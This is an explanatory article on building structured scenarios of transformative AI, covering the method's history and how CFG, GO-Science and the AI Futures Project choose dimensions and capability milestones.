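# Structured scenarios of transformative AI: how capability, governance and time are combined

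## What a structured scenario is and where the method came from

A structured scenario is a description of a possible future, assembled from separate parts. In work on artificial intelligence, the parts usually include how capable AI systems become, how the companies that build them control them, and what governments demand of those companies. The writer decides which states each part could be in, chooses a consistent combination, and often describes year by year how the world moves from one combination to the next. Governments and research groups use such scenarios to plan for transformative AI, whose arrival nobody can yet date with much confidence.

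### Terms, with a small example

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The RAND research report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Because the term is defined by AI's effect on society, Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, prefers it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. For example, a dictatorship might transform society without AGI by using fairly narrow AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule permanent.

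This choice makes the date imprecise, since a company may build the decisive system well before society changes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, who may both be right.

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) collects scholars' complaints, going back to 1991, about confusion over the word "scenario". *Global-Change Scenarios*, a US government climate report, gives a minimal definition: "a description of potential future conditions", written to help people decide under uncertainty. For AI, Convergence Analysis defines a scenario more exactly, as a combination of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative attached. Together, these definitions make a scenario a description of a possible future, given as a set of values on chosen dimensions, a story over time, or both.

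A dimension is a feature of the world that can turn out in different ways and matters to the outcome; many writers say parameter, variable or critical uncertainty instead. A value is one of the states a dimension can take. A configuration is one choice of value for every dimension at once. Suppose a writer picks three dimensions and follows them for three years:

| Dimension | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
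|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | AI does most coding | AI does all coding | AI runs whole research projects |
| Internal governance (a company's control of its own models) | Company checks itself | Company checks itself | Outside auditors can halt training |
| External governance (constraints from governments) | Voluntary commitments | National licensing law | Binding international agreement in force |

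Each row follows one dimension and each column is a configuration. The 2029 column alone would already be a scenario, though a thin one, because it describes a single year. To turn the table into a story, the writer has to explain the steps between columns, such as why the company let auditors in and what made rival governments sign an agreement a year after the first licensing law. If the writer can't find a believable explanation for a step, they have to change a cell.

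Planners also judge finished scenarios against a set of criteria, and *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual ones. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It should also be internally consistent, bear on the decision at hand, and challenge what its audience already expects. If there are several scenarios, they should differ in structure rather than just vary one base case.

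### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. For example, it might give a 40% chance that AI does all coding at some leading company by the end of 2028. After 2028, anyone can check whether the event happened and, over many such forecasts, whether the forecaster's percentages were accurate.

The table above also contains dates, but its writer need not believe that 2028 is the most likely year for the licensing law. The writer claims only that what the nine cells describe could happen together, in this order. All nine together are less probable than any one alone, so a reader who judged scenarios by their overall probability would reject every detailed one. It is more reasonable to ask whether a scenario is coherent and whether thinking it through would change a decision.

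### Zwicky's box, Kahn's stories and Shell's oil crisis

The two halves of the method, the grid and the story, have separate origins. The grid comes from Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, who developed morphological analysis in the 1940s, according to EBSCO's *Morphological analysis (problem-solving)*. He first used it in astrophysics and engineering design, according to *Applications of GMA* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015). *Morphological Analysis*, a university handbook, summarises the procedure from Zwicky's own book. The user states the problem concisely, finds and analyses every parameter that might matter to its solution, and builds a "morphological box" containing all the potential solutions. Each potential solution is a configuration, made up of one entry from each parameter's row. The user then examines these solutions and discards those that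 cannot work.

Zwicky's box does not represent time. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that methods of this family produce an end state and leave out the events that lead to it.

Those events were the speciality of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at RAND who later founded the Hudson Institute. SRI's *Scenario planning* names him as the usual candidate for founder of the field. In *The Use of Scenarios*, adapted from a book he wrote with Anthony Wiener, Kahn (1967) says a scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as a war. His best argument for writing scenarios is that they make analysts work through details. Analysts who stay abstract never work out a particular chain of events because no single chain seems worth the trouble, but they can learn a good deal from even a few arbitrary cases. Working through cases also exposes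 the branching points, where a critical choice sends events one way or another.

Critics told Kahn that scenarios could be so unrealistic that they misled people. He answered that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that any fault lay with particular scenarios, not with the method. This is fair, but it leaves readers to judge each scenario's plausibility on their own, and Kahn himself thought that events most observers would have called implausible were likely to happen. He also conceded that a scenario may be of little or no help with the possibilities it leaves out.

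The best-known business use followed at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, the economist who ran its scenario work from 1971 to 1981, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are often right because the world often stays the same, but that they fail when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, five prominent forecasters gave a median prediction of 2.1% US growth for 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

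Wack first tried an alternative in Shell's French company. He crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and the French oil regime (liberalised or unchanged), to get a grid of four scenarios. These were little use, because crossing obvious uncertainties gave Shell only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. A second set of four scenarios, for the whole group, was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top management still could not act on it.

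It helped to separate what was uncertain from what Wack called predetermined, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the towns downstream will flood within days. Wack's team applied the same reasoning to each oil-producing country. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so its interest would shift from pumping more oil to charging more for it. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. A supply squeeze was therefore coming, and only its timing and the reactions to it were uncertain.

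In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, the oil supply broke down. The second described what would have to be true for supply to hold up, and included what became known as the "three miracles" scenario. This scenario required large oil finds in every region at once, producers happy to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident in a system with no spare capacity. Managers who had counted on business as usual could now see that it depended on such conditions.

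The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the 1975 date in Shell's scenarios. Wack still counted the work a success because management had thought through an event of that kind. Even by his account the success was partial, since no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentation. He was also judging his own method, and Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether scenario planning corrects planners' biases.

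### The move into AI

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story of AI progress. He had meant to continue it to AGI but "chickened out", as he put it in a later post for the AI Futures Project, and stopped at 2026. Between April and September 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 50 experts for research that informed five scenarios for 2030. In 2024 Convergence Analysis began a programme to map AI scenarios and test strategies across them, focusing mainly on futures in which transformative AI arrives within ten years. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, by then head of the AI Futures Project, and four co-authors released *AI 2027*, a detailed account, with two alternative endings, of the arrival of superhuman AI. In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed it with *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence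 (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

These projects take different forms. The British work is a scenario set, meaning several contrasting scenarios built from the same dimensions. The updated version, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, uses six critical uncertainties to build five futures, with names ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is a single-path scenario, one detailed story told period by period, and the think tank CFG distinguishes it from the multi-branch sets for that reason. *AI 2027* is also a single-path scenario despite its two endings, because one storyline leads up to the point where they diverge. A set makes planners consider several futures, but it has room for only modest detail on each. A single path provides the detail Kahn wanted but doesn't cover anything off that path.

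They also differ in purpose. GO-Science wants policies that would work in any of its futures. *AI 2027* aims for "predictive accuracy", and its introduction says it is not a recommendation. *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Semafor described it in July 2026 as advocacy for a temporary US–Chinese pause in frontier research. But its recommendation includes a forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 had the two governments not acted. A reader who expects superintelligence much later has less reason to accept the plan's drawbacks.

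Predictive scenarios also need careful reading, because the year in the title may not be the year the authors expect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been a nuisance. The most likely year can easily differ from the median. If a forecaster gives 15% to dates before 2027, 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2028. Alexander and others on the team had even later medians, and he suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, one that moves faster than about four in five of the possibilities.

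### Why AI planners looked beyond forecasts

In 2024, Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis made the fullest argument for applying the method to AI. Good forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a class of similar past events. There is no such class for many questions about AI risk, such as how likely a civilisation is to come safely through the arrival of transformative AI.

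Katzke then argued, from the evidence available at the time, that neither experts nor forecasters had made up for the gap. AI researchers in a large survey gave such different answers that few of them could be close to the truth, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the crowd only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different set of questions, rated Metaculus more favorably but also found that AI questions tend to be harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute had domain experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on short-range questions, debate for months, but the experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI remained much higher than the superforecasters'.

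Katzke concluded from this that planners should test strategies against several futures instead of relying on one. He noted that a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone still has to judge which scenarios are more likely. That judgment has the same weakness he found in forecasts, but the questions are narrower by then and may be easier to answer.

RAND's review two years later is less dismissive. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of the text and then checked and revised it, grade the signals that people use to judge AI timelines. The grades measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate it has proved. Specific date predictions and forecasts of economic impact get "low". Trends in computing power and capital investment get "high", as does the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. On Metaculus,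 for instance, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

One survey in the review helps explain the low grade for dates. Researchers gave a median of 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the gap is reasonable, since full automation also requires employers to adopt the technology, but 69 years is a lot to explain that way. The high grade for the direction of movement is more open to question because it relies on several methods having shifted together. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

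Their advice to governments is close to Katzke's. They want forecasts to serve as "scenario-structuring tools", much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to estimate how timelines would shift under different investments or diplomatic choices, because a 20% chance of some event gives an official little help in judging whether a given policy would change that figure. Some of the forecasters they consider credible expected AGI within one to four years, so much of the preparation they recommend might not be finished in time.

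## Choosing the dimensions of a scenario

Before a scenario can help an official judge a policy, its writer has to choose which features of the world to vary. There are many candidates, such as chip supply, elections, public opinion, computer security at AI companies, and a war over Taiwan. Many of these affect one another, and each one the writer adds at least doubles the number of possible futures, so choosing dimensions mostly means deciding what to leave out.

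### From 25 drivers to nine

The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published an unusually full record of how it chose the dimensions for the AI scenarios it wrote between August 2024 and April 2025. Over several rounds of discussion, its team identified 25 developments that could shape the course of advanced AI, although its published tables list only 22.

CFG put a candidate on this first list only if CFG judged that a change in it would alter a high-stakes choice, such as where billions in AI investment go, what an international agreement contains or what safety researchers work on. Many things pass this test, and the list included a global recession, the 2024 US presidential election and the possibility that half of Americans come to see AI systems as conscious.

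CFG narrowed its list mainly by testing drivers for causal independence. Upstream drivers matter mainly because they change something later in the causal chain, while downstream drivers mostly follow from others already on the list. CFG kept drivers from the middle of the chain and tried to include only those that added variation the others did not.

Public backlash failed this test despite its great importance. CFG defined it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. Such a backlash would make companies more likely to stop building larger models and governments more likely to sign a safety agreement. The agreement is already a dimension, and a halt to larger models would mainly affect whether AI ever learns to automate AI research, which is also a dimension. Once a writer has fixed those two values, backlash would change little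 else. Chip shortages and recession also failed, because they matter mostly by making automated research less likely.

CFG also excluded job loss, defined as US unemployment at least five percentage points higher because of AI. It reasoned that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the dimension for automated research "partially" captures. This is the weakest of its exclusions, because two countries with the same AI could have very different unemployment, depending on what employers choose to do with it and what the law allows.

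A driver dropped from the grid can still appear in the story. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' published scenarios, *The future of AI*, hackers get hold of an uncensored AI model, attacks multiply and protests erupt in major capitals. Backlash is a result of other events here, but it could be a cause in a different story.

The test also excludes upstream drivers, which are often the ones that policy can reach. CFG classed information security at AI companies as upstream, because weak security matters mainly by letting models leak or helping China catch up. That is a fair claim about causes, but a government can require better security by law, unlike a one-year lead over a rival. A planner who works only from the nine remaining dimensions therefore has to add security back as a possible action.

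### Definitions that someone could check

"Powerful open models" is not yet a usable dimension, since two readers could look at the same world and disagree about whether it contains any. An operational definition says what observation would settle the question. CFG turned each of its nine dimensions into a statement that is either true or false:

| Dimension | True when |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably plans and completes tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs, and roughly matches people on tests of agents |
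| Automated AI research | AI could speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools suffice to prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that robustly gives AI their own goals, even where people can no longer judge its work |
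| Narrow US lead | The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can obtain the weights of a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, for example of over $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage through AI |
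| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on developing the most powerful models |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer's permission. The threshold of 10²⁷ is measured in arithmetic operations used in training. CFG took Grok 3 as the largest training run of 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, a little under half the threshold.

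Definitions like these make it easier to see where writers disagree with each other or contradict themselves. The table defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but CFG later describes it as at least a year when explaining why a narrow lead and a clear front-runner cannot normally go together. That explanation works only with the first definition, because if the leading US company is a year ahead of everyone, it is also a year ahead of China, and the US lead isn't narrow.

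Yes-or-no definitions also lose information. With a one-year cutoff, leads of 11 and 13 months get different values, while leads of 13 months and five years get the same one. The length of a lead is also hard to measure when companies keep their best models private.

Another weakness of the threshold for open models is that it uses computing power as a stand-in for danger. Matthijs Maas describes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* how such stand-ins stop serving their purpose. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, initially 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. In AI, cheaper training can make a threshold outdated. In January 2025, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system that, according to GO-Science,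 had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent. An open model could thus become dangerous well before anyone uses 10²⁷ operations to train one.

### Thresholds that events have overtaken

CFG stopped adding events in April 2025, and by late 2026 some of its 25 uncertainties were no longer uncertain. One was the 2024 US election, which took place while the work was still going on. Another was "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion people using AI every week. GO-Science puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 200 million in mid-2024 and 800 million in late 2025. The threshold counts users of all AI systems, so the world has almost certainly crossed it.

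Among the nine core dimensions, the five-step threshold for useful agents now looks low, though whether agents can meet it reliably is still debatable. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The narrow US lead also looks true. In June 2026 GO-Science wrote that China had ended America's uncontested leadership and led the world in open-weight systems.

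Training runs have very probably passed 10²⁷ operations as well. CFG assumed that the largest run would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year even in its slowest scenario, which takes the 2024 figure to about 1.15 × 10²⁷ in 2025. But that figure includes models with closed weights, and the threshold applies only to models whose weights are public. The compute-efficient training that made Chinese open models competitive also helps them stay below the threshold. The definition could therefore remain unmet after the situation it was meant to detect has arrived.

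The threefold speed-up of AI research is harder to judge from outside, because a company can meet the definition with an ability it isn't using. As a rough gauge, CFG used RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks that both AI systems and human experts have attempted. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, where 1 matches a strong reference solution, and CFG expected scores to level off before about 1.7. With such a ceiling, scores can show that AI is good at those seven tasks, but not how much faster a whole laboratory works.

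It is still uncertain whether countries will reach the multilateral agreement. No binding agreement of that breadth exists, and GO-Science described cooperation in 2026 as increasingly fragmented.

Once the value of a dimension is known, that dimension no longer separates one possible future from another. Nine yes-or-no dimensions allow 512 configurations, and settling two of them leaves 128. Scenarios that depend on the other value can no longer happen. CFG had a mild form of this problem before it published. DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open models while it was revising, so it wrote a new ending for its fastest scenario, with developers spread more widely around the world.

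If AI development has already passed a threshold set in an earlier scenario, a planner can raise the threshold or treat the matter as settled and vary something else. Raising it suits cases where the original worry remains, such as dangerous open models. Britain's health department took the second approach when it adapted the GO-Science scenarios. It assumed high AI capability because its strategic question was how the health and care system would deploy and govern AI and get value from it.

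### Why GO-Science redrew its list

GO-Science scores six critical uncertainties from 1 to 5, whereas CFG used nine on/off variables. The six are capability, distribution and model access (who can build and use the best AI), security (whether AI stays under control and resists misuse), adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The ends of the scale mark the plausible extremes for 2030. Scores are relative to the present, so a 1 for capability still means AI much better than that of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. Such a scale goes out of date more slowly than a fixed count of operations, but no measurement can show whether the world has reached a 3 or a 4.

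GO-Science's first version, from 2023, had five uncertainties, one of which covered both how much people use AI and how this affects their jobs. GO-Science separated the two in 2026 to avoid confusing them. The split helps distinguish its scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, in which AI is about equally capable, matching most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, firms keep people involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, whereas in Transformation Economy, firms push people out of most tasks and large numbers of office workers lose their jobs. Adoption is also faster in Transformation Economy, so the effect on jobs isn't the only difference, but a measure of use alone would not show whether AI assists workers or replaces them.

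CFG gave up this distinction when it classed job loss as downstream. The users differ, which makes the two choices less contradictory than they look. Many of CFG's core dimensions concern races, treaties and the spread of dangerous models, and for those purposes the writer can add unemployment later, when filling in the story. GO-Science serves every government department, and some of them need to know about jobs first.

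GO-Science's other change was to move shortages of computing power and data, or "constraints", into capability, with which they correlate more directly. In 2023 they had shared an uncertainty with ownership and access. The scenario Open Frontier shows why that grouping was awkward. In it, conflict disrupts supply chains, computing power runs short and AI progress slows after 2028, but open models nearly catch up with closed ones, and many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The scenario gets the minimum score for capability and the maximum for distribution. On a scale that combined shortages with access, scarce chips and wide access would have moved the score in opposite directions.

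The six are still not independent, and GO-Science sets out how each depends on the rest. More secure AI, for instance, is likely to get more autonomy and need less supervision, so it may displace more workers. GO-Science also generally assumes in its scenarios that people use AI more as it becomes more capable, but concedes that law, habit or restricted access could prevent this. Planners worried about very capable AI that few organisations manage to use will have to write that scenario themselves.

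### One planner's fact is another's choice

GO-Science deliberately left out an obvious driver, the UK government's own possible actions. Officials use the scenarios to test UK policies, so those policies can't also be built into them.

In the Institute for Law & AI study, Maas calls the features that "significantly determine the strategic nature" of the problem strategic parameters. These parameters determine which interventions are needed or feasible, and people who disagree about them will favour different plans. He sorts them into technical parameters, such as how soon advanced AI arrives, deployment parameters, such as who develops it, and governance parameters, such as which policy instruments work. He defines a lever as a tool that an important actor can use to change the outcome, the parameters or other actors' choices.

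In the literature review *Advanced AI governance*, Maas (2023) covers parameters and levers in separate parts and lists the levers by actor. Some subjects appear in both parts. For example, the organisation of the AI supply chain is a parameter, but the companies in the chip supply chain also have levers of their own. Katzke (2024) concludes more generally, in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, that a parameter that is rigid for one actor may be a lever for another. Some parameters are rigid for everybody, such as how general intelligence relates to the tendency to pursue goals. Others, such as international safety standards, are things somebody is currently trying to change.

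CFG's multilateral agreement by definition requires the US, the EU and China, so each of them can block it or help bring it about. For a small country, the agreement is closer to an outside condition. These major powers and small countries should not use the same grid without changes. If Washington treats the agreement purely as background, it overlooks one of its own options, while a small country that treats it as a choice will make plans it can't carry out.

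The planner's question can also dictate the whole list. In Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield ask whether European regulators could still enforce competition law as AI advances. They choose six variables and explain each by its effect on enforcement:

- **Capability.** Very capable AI could help a company hide a cartel or the extent of its market power.
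- **Speed of development.** If AI develops quickly, a fine may arrive years after competitors have left the market.
- **Key inputs.** If computing power is the bottleneck, regulators can measure it and order a company to give some up. Skilled staff may leave instead, and data brings privacy law into play.
- **Design of the system.** Regulators can split a collection of separate AI services into separate companies more easily than they can split a single agent.
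- **Number of actors.** A single dominant company's market power is easier to prove.
- **Nature of the actor.** A state, or a company close to one, may claim sovereign immunity.

Few planners outside competition law care whether a regulator could break up an AI system. Hua and Belfield have no variable for whether developers can align AI with their goals, a question central to CFG. Alignment would matter greatly to the world, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a regulator can prove that a company abused its dominance.

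### How many dimensions to keep

A reader can take in every combination at once when there are few dimensions. The OECD used two for its scenarios of global AI governance, which were safety and responsibility, and inclusion and access. In one scenario governance achieves both, in another it achieves neither, and in the remaining two it prioritizes one over the other. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* also uses two, the time until advanced AI arrives and the difficulty of aligning it, to assess which strategy suits which situation.

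Omitting a dimension from a scenario is risky because including it might have reversed the conclusion. Katzke illustrates this with the date of AGI and the difficulty of alignment. Most people who worry about AI risk would rather have AGI in 20 years than in five, and would rather alignment were easy than hard. But if alignment is easy, AGI may do more good than harm, and the earlier date could be better. A planner who varied only the date would miss this possibility.

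Adding dimensions reveals such effects, but soon there are too many combinations to read. Katzke puts the limit for reasoning through them by hand at around four to six dimensions, depending on how many values each can take. Hua and Belfield reached that limit with the paper version of their study, which by Katzke's count allows 486 combinations. They examined nearly every variable separately instead, which made the work manageable but missed the effects of combining them. Kilian and colleagues used 14 dimensions, which gave over 15 million combinations, and needed a computer to find a handful worth describing. Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence one another and the risk of catastrophe. Katzke considers this approach fragile because a diagram of causes is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented.

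| Work | Question | Dimensions | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Which policies hold up in different AI futures? | Useful agents; automated AI research; guardrails; scalable alignment; narrow US lead; clear front-runner; open-weight models; US–China rivalry; multilateral agreement | True or false |
| GO-Science | How should UK departments prepare for 2030? | Capability; distribution and access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | Scores from 1 to 5 |
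| Hua and Belfield | Can regulators still enforce EU competition law? | Capability; speed; key inputs; system design; number of actors; nature of actor | Mostly points along a range |
| OECD | What does global AI governance put first? | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | Achieved or not |
| *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* | Which strategy suits which situation? | Time until advanced AI; difficulty of alignment | Points along a range |

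The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine dimensions but introduces them with two, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or many compete. This is easier to remember, but a reader can't reconstruct the scenarios from it. Two variables with two values each make four combinations, and the Centre presents five scenarios with two endings each. Both endings of its slowest scenario combine gradual progress with many competing actors. In one, people settle into life with cheap, useful AI. In the other, a company publishes a powerful open model, outsiders break its guardrails and automated hacking spreads around the world. The two variables don't distinguish these endings, though a government would prepare for them quite differently.

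## Describing AI capability in levels and milestones

Many other dimensions of a scenario depend on how capable AI becomes, so writers need to state capability in a form that the rest of the scenario can use. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) uses a single threshold, which AI has either crossed or not. GO-Science scores capability from 1 to 5. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, estimates when AI will reach each of a sequence of milestones. A single threshold is the easiest to combine with other dimensions. Dated milestones take far more work, but they let a planner consider how long a government would have between stages.

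### A threefold speed-up of research

CFG sets its threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D) at a threefold speed-up, meaning that AI research advances three times as fast with AI help as it would without. This ratio is the AI research progress multiplier, which the AI Futures Project now calls "AI R&D uplift".

At 3x, a company makes a year's progress in four months, and at 1.5x, in eight. The comparison is always with research done without AI, so a company that moves from 1.5x to 3x has doubled its speed.

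When AI speeds up only one activity in a project, the multiplier for the whole project is smaller than the speedup of that activity. Suppose a 12-month project involves six months of coding and six months of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months, and the multiplier is only about 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the multiplier would be only 2.

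The multiplier covers research progress but not economic output. Output also depends on customers adopting the new models and reorganising their work around them, and faster AI research does little to speed up building permits or clinical trials. If a company ran its research at 3x but kept the resulting models to itself for months, national output would hardly change. A writer who sets the multiplier to 3 still has to decide separately what happens to growth and jobs.

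The multiplier is hard to measure. Researchers' own reports are unreliable, since one METR study found that people consistently overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

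That is below CFG's line, though the top of the range reaches it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgement.

Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold, and in November 2026 people disagreed about whether the company had met it, even though the answer is a simple yes or no. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Early that month the company said it "may imminently meet" the condition. Cotra,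 who works at METR but not on the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

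Much of this turns on the words "or expects", which let a company meet the threshold before anyone has measured the speed-up.

### GO-Science's five points

On GO-Science's scale, a capability score of 1 means that constraints have slowed progress. At this level, AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones and isn't fully reliable. It supports scientific discoveries, but it can't drive breakthroughs on its own or keep learning once in use. A score of 5 means that progress has accelerated and AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. It learns from its mistakes, produces breakthrough insights and coordinates with people and other AI systems.

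The scale itself has no descriptions for 2, 3 and 4. An annex helps by setting out three trajectories to 2030, which correspond to the scores 1, 3 and 5 in the scenarios:

| Score and scenarios | General level in 2030 | Length of task AI completes | Effect on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Beats experts where a computer can check the answer, as in software; weaker at key cognitive abilities | Days of an experienced person's work, in those fields | Speeds it up without fully automating it |
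| 3: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | A month or longer | Automates a large share, with diminishing returns |
| 5: Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Any length | Sets off rapid self-improvement |

These descriptions can show that AI is better at some tasks than others, which a threshold cannot. Even in the slowest trajectory, AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at negotiating, setting goals and making value judgements. A department concerned with cyberattacks and one that plans social care can therefore read the same entry and reach different conclusions about how advanced the AI is.

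The numerical scores are less useful than the descriptions. The scores show only the order, so the step from 1 to 3 may be much smaller or larger than the step from 3 to 5, and averaging them would be meaningless. No scenario scores 2 or 4, so planners have no account of cases such as AI that does most remote work but is only starting to automate its own development.

Older scales mostly tracked progress towards human-level generality. Sarma and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's 2024 "Levels of AGI", which included a scale of autonomy, and a 2025 test of ten cognitive domains on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The AI Futures Project largely abandoned the term AGI and built its milestones around AI research, where new abilities can change the speed of later progress.

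### From automated coder to superintelligence

Each milestone in the AI Futures Model has a short definition and a more exact test:

| Milestone | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff | With no human coders, today's company would go as fast as with human coders and no AI; the AC may use 5% of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can fully automate AI R&D, making human researchers obsolete | Chooses research as well as a staff whose members all match the company's best researcher, using 1% of its computing power; also qualifies as an AC |
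| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Leads the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher | Same limits on computing power as a SAR |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | As for TED-AI, but at this higher standard |

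In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the first of these more simply: an AI company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A SAR needs "research taste" as well as coding skill. Research taste is the ability to set research directions, pick the experiments worth running and learn from the results. The limits on computing power matter because a company needs most of its chips for those experiments, so a system that could match the staff only by using the whole data centre would not help much.

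The model defines a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) using standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group. If the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR has to be another six above the best, or nine above the median. Nobody can observe a human at that level, so the definition is exact but hard to apply. The AI Futures Project calls its step from research ability to general ability very rough, which makes its dates for TED-AI and ASI less reliable than those for coding.

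A forecast can appear to change when only the definition of a milestone has changed. The model behind *AI 2027* used a milestone called the "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. An Automated Coder (AC) can be much less efficient, so it should arrive sooner, even if nobody's view of AI progress has changed.

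### Time horizon as a sign of progress

The original model linked the first milestone to a measurable quantity, METR's time horizon, which is the source of the task lengths GO-Science cites. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks and measures each task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. It then fits a curve to an AI model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

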